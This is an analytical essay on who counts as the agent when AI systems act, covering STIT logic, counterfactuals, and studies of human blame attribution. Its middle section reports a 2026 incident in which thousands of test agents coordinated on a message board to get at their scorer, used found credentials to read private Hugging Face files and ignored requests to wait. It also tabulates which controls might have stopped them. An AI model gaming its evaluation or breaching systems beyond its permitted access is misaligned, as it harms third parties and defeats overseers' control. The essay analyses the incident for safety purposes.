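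The third result comes closest to testing for a self variable because it separates the character's interests from those of "you". The model's score had a larger effect than Alpha's gains, about 6 points versus 1 in Gemma and 11 versus 3 in Qwen. But the stakes weren't comparable, and a model could also give more weight to instructions that address it directly without representing itself as something that persists over time.

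Measures of success don't settle the matter. Levine cites the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a system completes about half the time. On a set of software tasks, it had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. The time horizon measures what a system can achieve under the usual conditions, but not how its behaviour would change if success required something else. Levine also notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. Gemma may conceal the tip because it expects concealment to help, or because it is continuing the story the way stories about insider trading usually go.

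To predict how a frozen model adapts within a conversation, a modeller needs variables for the text so far and for the decision rule that this text produces. If Ada tells a chatbot that her umbrella leaks, it can stop recommending the umbrella for the rest of the conversation. If she starts a new conversation without mentioning the leak, it may recommend the umbrella again. A variable for the character the model plays can help if the text also changes that character.

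## When several systems act together, what does naming the agent add?

If a chatbot tells Ada to take her umbrella, she might credit the chatbot, the company that trained it or the program that fetched the forecast. All three contributed to the advice, so it isn't obvious which one to call the agent. Logicians have studied a simpler version of this problem, which is to determine who brought about a result when several people act at once.

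### Actions without agents, agents without actions

Some logics describe what an action does but, in their basic forms, have no symbol for the agent who does it. In propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning about programs, the formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every way of carrying out the action α. Similarly, in the situation calculus, do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing a in situation s. (Unlike Pearl's do-operator, this do doesn't replace an equation.)

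The logic of "seeing to it that", or STIT, has agents and choices but, in its basic form, no names for actions. At any moment many histories are possible, where a history is a complete course of events. An agent's choice leaves only some of them open. At a given moment in a given history, agent a sees to it that φ if two conditions hold:

- φ is true on every history that a's choice leaves open.
- φ is false on at least one history that was possible at that moment.

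The second condition, which some versions omit, prevents anyone from seeing to it that 2 + 2 = 4.

Suppose a room has a lamp and two switches, and the lamp is on if at least one switch is up. Ada and her neighbour are both in the room and can both reach the left switch. Dynamic logic can state that the lamp is on after someone raises this switch:

[raise left] lamp on

But the formula is true whoever raises the left switch. To express that *Ada* saw to it that the light is on, the logician has to replace "raise left" with two actions, "Ada raises left" and "the neighbour raises left", and record which one happened. STIT, by contrast, can express that Ada saw to it that the light is on, but not that she used the left switch, because it represents her choice only as a set of histories. *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto 2020) adds types of action to STIT so that it can also express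 which switch she used.

Now give Ada one switch and her neighbour the other, and suppose both raise their switches at the same moment. Whether Ada lit the room depends on the wiring and on what "lit" means:

| Wiring | Was Ada's choice enough for light? | Would the lamp be off if only Ada had chosen differently? | Was her choice a necessary part of some sufficient set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
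| Either switch is enough | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both switches are needed | No | Yes | Yes |

The STIT operator uses the first of these three tests. With the first wiring, Ada and her neighbour each see to it that the light is on, although neither made a difference. With the second, neither sees to it, although either could have kept the room dark. STIT also applies to groups, and under both wirings the pair sees to it that the light is on. Lawyers call the other two tests the but-for test and the NESS test, and Canavotto builds versions of both into STIT to analyse who is causally responsible for a result.

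All this assumes that the two switches can be in any of the four combinations. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, call this independence the central axiom of STIT, meaning that one agent's choice can't restrict what another can choose at the same time. The axiom allows correlated choices, so two people with identical habits can satisfy it. But Ada and her neighbour would violate it if her switch locked the neighbour's in place, and Canavotto notes that STIT has trouble with agents who don't act independently.

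### What the neighbour would have done

To apply the but-for test, we consider what would have happened if Ada had acted differently, which can depend on what other people would then have done. In *Choice-Driven Counterfactuals*, Canavotto and Pacuit (2022) combine STIT with the standard logic of counterfactuals, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. They add a default behavior for each agent and call an action deviant if it departs from it.

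Suppose either switch is enough to light the lamp. Ada raises hers at eight. Her neighbour normally leaves his down, but at nine he raises it without noticing the lamp. Would the lamp have been on at ten if Ada had left her switch down? Canavotto and Pacuit compare two kinds of model. Roughly, a rewind model returns to eight o'clock and replays the evening with everyone following their defaults, so the neighbour leaves his switch down and the lamp is off. An independence model keeps the neighbour's actual choice because it didn't depend on Ada, so the lamp is on.

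A structural causal model gives the same answer as the independence model here, because in a question about a particular evening the noise terms keep the values they had that evening, including whatever made the neighbour raise his switch. Keeping them fixed seems right for deciding whether Ada made a difference. The rewind answer is more useful for deciding what to expect tomorrow if she leaves her switch down.

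Neither answer requires a variable for Ada. The model contains variables for her switch, her neighbour's switch and the lamp. The label "Ada's" is an index that marks whose action the first variable represents. It has no equation and its value never changes, so nobody can intervene on it.

A modeller could turn the index into a variable for who stands at the left switch, with the values "Ada" and "the neighbour". This would be useful if the two took turns and the neighbour more often forgot to raise the switch. But the variable would then affect the lamp only through their different decision rules. The index, which isn't an agent variable in the strict sense, is enough to say that Ada lit the room.

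### A thousand agents and one message board

With an AI system, it is harder to decide what to index. Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A running instance is one copy of the model working on a task. Surrounding software passes the instance's commands to other programs, a user sets the task, and a developer trains and tests the system. If a model writes a command to delete a file and the software runs it, the causal structure is like that of the lamp that needs both switches. The deletion requires both the model and the software, so either could have prevented it.

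The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved all these levels. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program, on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

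The agent that started the board had an impossible task and was asking others for ideas. As its computing budget ran down, it gave its notes to an agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agent that started the board had also asked for a way into restricted data on Hugging Face, which the test's instructions didn't mention. Another agent found working credentials, then a way to read private files, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in.

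Levine may be right that the goal of hacking the site spread from another AI agent, but the records suggest that most agents had reasons of their own to adopt it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each:

- 97 wanted access to the program that would score their answers, or information about it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
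- 25 had an assignment from another agent, or were taking a share of the work.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

So the board mostly seems to have given the agents a new way to pursue a goal they already had. The labels may contain errors, because the researchers had no time to check them closely and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for their analysis.

### Which unit is the actor?

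Wijk and colleagues mainly treat running instances as the actors. They follow individual agents by the names the agents gave themselves, and trace what each one sent to the others. They also describe a "collective" that reached results that probably no single agent would have reached alone.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI refers to models, agents, workloads and an "agent collective". It says the research model primarily drove the intrusion and attributes the main chain of steps to "an instance of this model, harnessed as an agent". Wijk and colleagues divide that chain among several instances. In their account, the agent that first read private files wasn't the one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The two accounts agree if "the actor" means the model's weights, which the instances shared, but not if it means a single running copy.

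OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), written for the general public, says that "OpenAI models" circumvented the controls. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the company as the actor, because it missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The best reason to treat the collective as an agent is that some instances risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. A modeller would predict this by assuming that the board as a whole is trying to fool the scorer, but not by assuming that each instance cares only about its own score. Grouping by shared utility, as in *Discovering Agents*, might then merge many instances into one agent. But a model of separate instances, some of which want to help the others, makes the same prediction. It can also explain why instances sometimes ignored one another's requests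 to wait, which is harder to explain with a single decision-maker.

### What would have prevented the attack?

An example with invented numbers shows why the level matters. Suppose 700 agents each independently have a 1% chance of finding a way in. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%, and removing one agent leaves it at 99.9%. But if a change to the weights or the software reduces each agent's chance to 0.01%, the total falls to 1 − 0.9999⁷⁰⁰, or about 7%. The real agents shared what they found, so their chances weren't independent, and removing the agent that found the credentials might have mattered more than this example suggests.

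The two reports give evidence about changes at several levels:

| Level | Possible change | What happened or what tests found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One instance | It refuses to take part. | One agent refused, and the attack continued. |
| Many instances | They stop at the same time. | Many stopped early on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. |
| Weights | Training stops rewarding cheating and probing. | Both had become more common during training. |
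| Surrounding software | The agents run with the software and instructions that customers get. | In later tests, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. |
| Task | OpenAI removes the tasks that no model has solved. | These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. |
| Developer | Staff stop the test at the first alert. | Staff linked an alert on 27 June to the test but advised that it could go on. |

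The evidence for changing the software is the most direct, because OpenAI changed it and measured the difference, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. The fall in activity on 12 July is harder to interpret, because the main coordinators had stopped but the attack had also failed to produce much information about the scorer. The evidence about training shows a trend, but not what a differently trained model would have done. The task percentages mean that an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely as any other to come up on the board. This fits OpenAI's explanation that agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to succeed, though it doesn't prove that removing those tasks would have prevented the attack.

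These explanations are compatible, so we don't need to divide a single cause among them. Better software might have prevented the attack, and so might stopping the test in June, just as either person could have kept the room dark when the lamp needed both switches. OpenAI trained the AI model, chose the tasks and ran the test, so a causal model with separate nodes for "user" and "developer" would need to record, for example with an index, that the same organisation filled both roles.

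A single instance could also change the outcome when the others had given it that power. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. To predict this, a modeller needs to know the rule about vetoes and which agent had asked for consent, and can't learn either from the weights alone.

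### How people divide the causes

People who judge an incident may not distinguish these levels. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies in Britain and the United States, with 50 people in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story in which someone hacks bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how able it was to foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

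The second and third studies gave these average ratings for causing the losses. The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the differences:

| Story | Human | AI | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The human tells the AI to make money by hacking banks, and it does. | 82 | 62 | 0.52 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking. | 51 | 80 | 0.69 |
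| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking. | 48 | 78 | 0.58 |
| The AI tells the human to make money by hacking banks, and the human does. | 83 | 57 | 0.67 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and the human chooses hacking. | 92 | 25 | about 1.8 |

(Carro and Lagnado report the last effect size as 0.28, but their test statistic implies about 1.8.) The first study used only the second story and found a similar gap, with ratings of 42 for the human and 80 for the AI.

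When one party gave the full order and the other carried it out, people rated the human higher in either role. So their ratings depended on who filled each role, even when the roles stayed the same. But this doesn't show that they believe in an agent over and above its states. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order, which is a belief about its decision rule. This explanation fits the first and fourth stories. It fits the third less well, because the AI there has far more autonomy than in the second but gets about the same rating.

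The ratings also depend on more than what people think would have prevented the harm. In the first story, participants judged the losses about equally unlikely without the human and without the AI, but still rated the human 20 points higher as a cause. As with Kant's rules about imputing results, something other than the causal graph seems to influence whom people single out as a cause.

The fourth study added a developer, who in one version had found that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, and in the other had skipped the safety tests. People rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, even when the AI had chosen the hacking itself, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between versions. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, especially when the AI had chosen the hacking, but hardly changed the AI's.

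In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had ordered the hacking, people rated the user 89, the language model 52 and the tool 57, and the difference between the last two wasn't significant. When the user had asked only for money, the ratings were 25, 69 and 78, and the tool's rating was significantly higher than the language model's.

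The user gave the same instruction as in the second story, where the AI was a single system, but the user's rating was only half as high. Carro and Lagnado think people may spread responsibility over more parties when a story describes more of them. However, they compared two separate studies instead of assigning people to the versions at random. Participants averaged about 45 years old in the later study and 38 in the earlier one, so differences between the samples might explain some of the drop.

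They also report that splitting the AI made people see it as less of a cause, but this compares the undivided system's rating of 80 with the language model's rating of 69. People rated the tool that did the hacking 78, almost the same as the undivided system, so whether the AI's rating fell depends on which part counts as "the AI".
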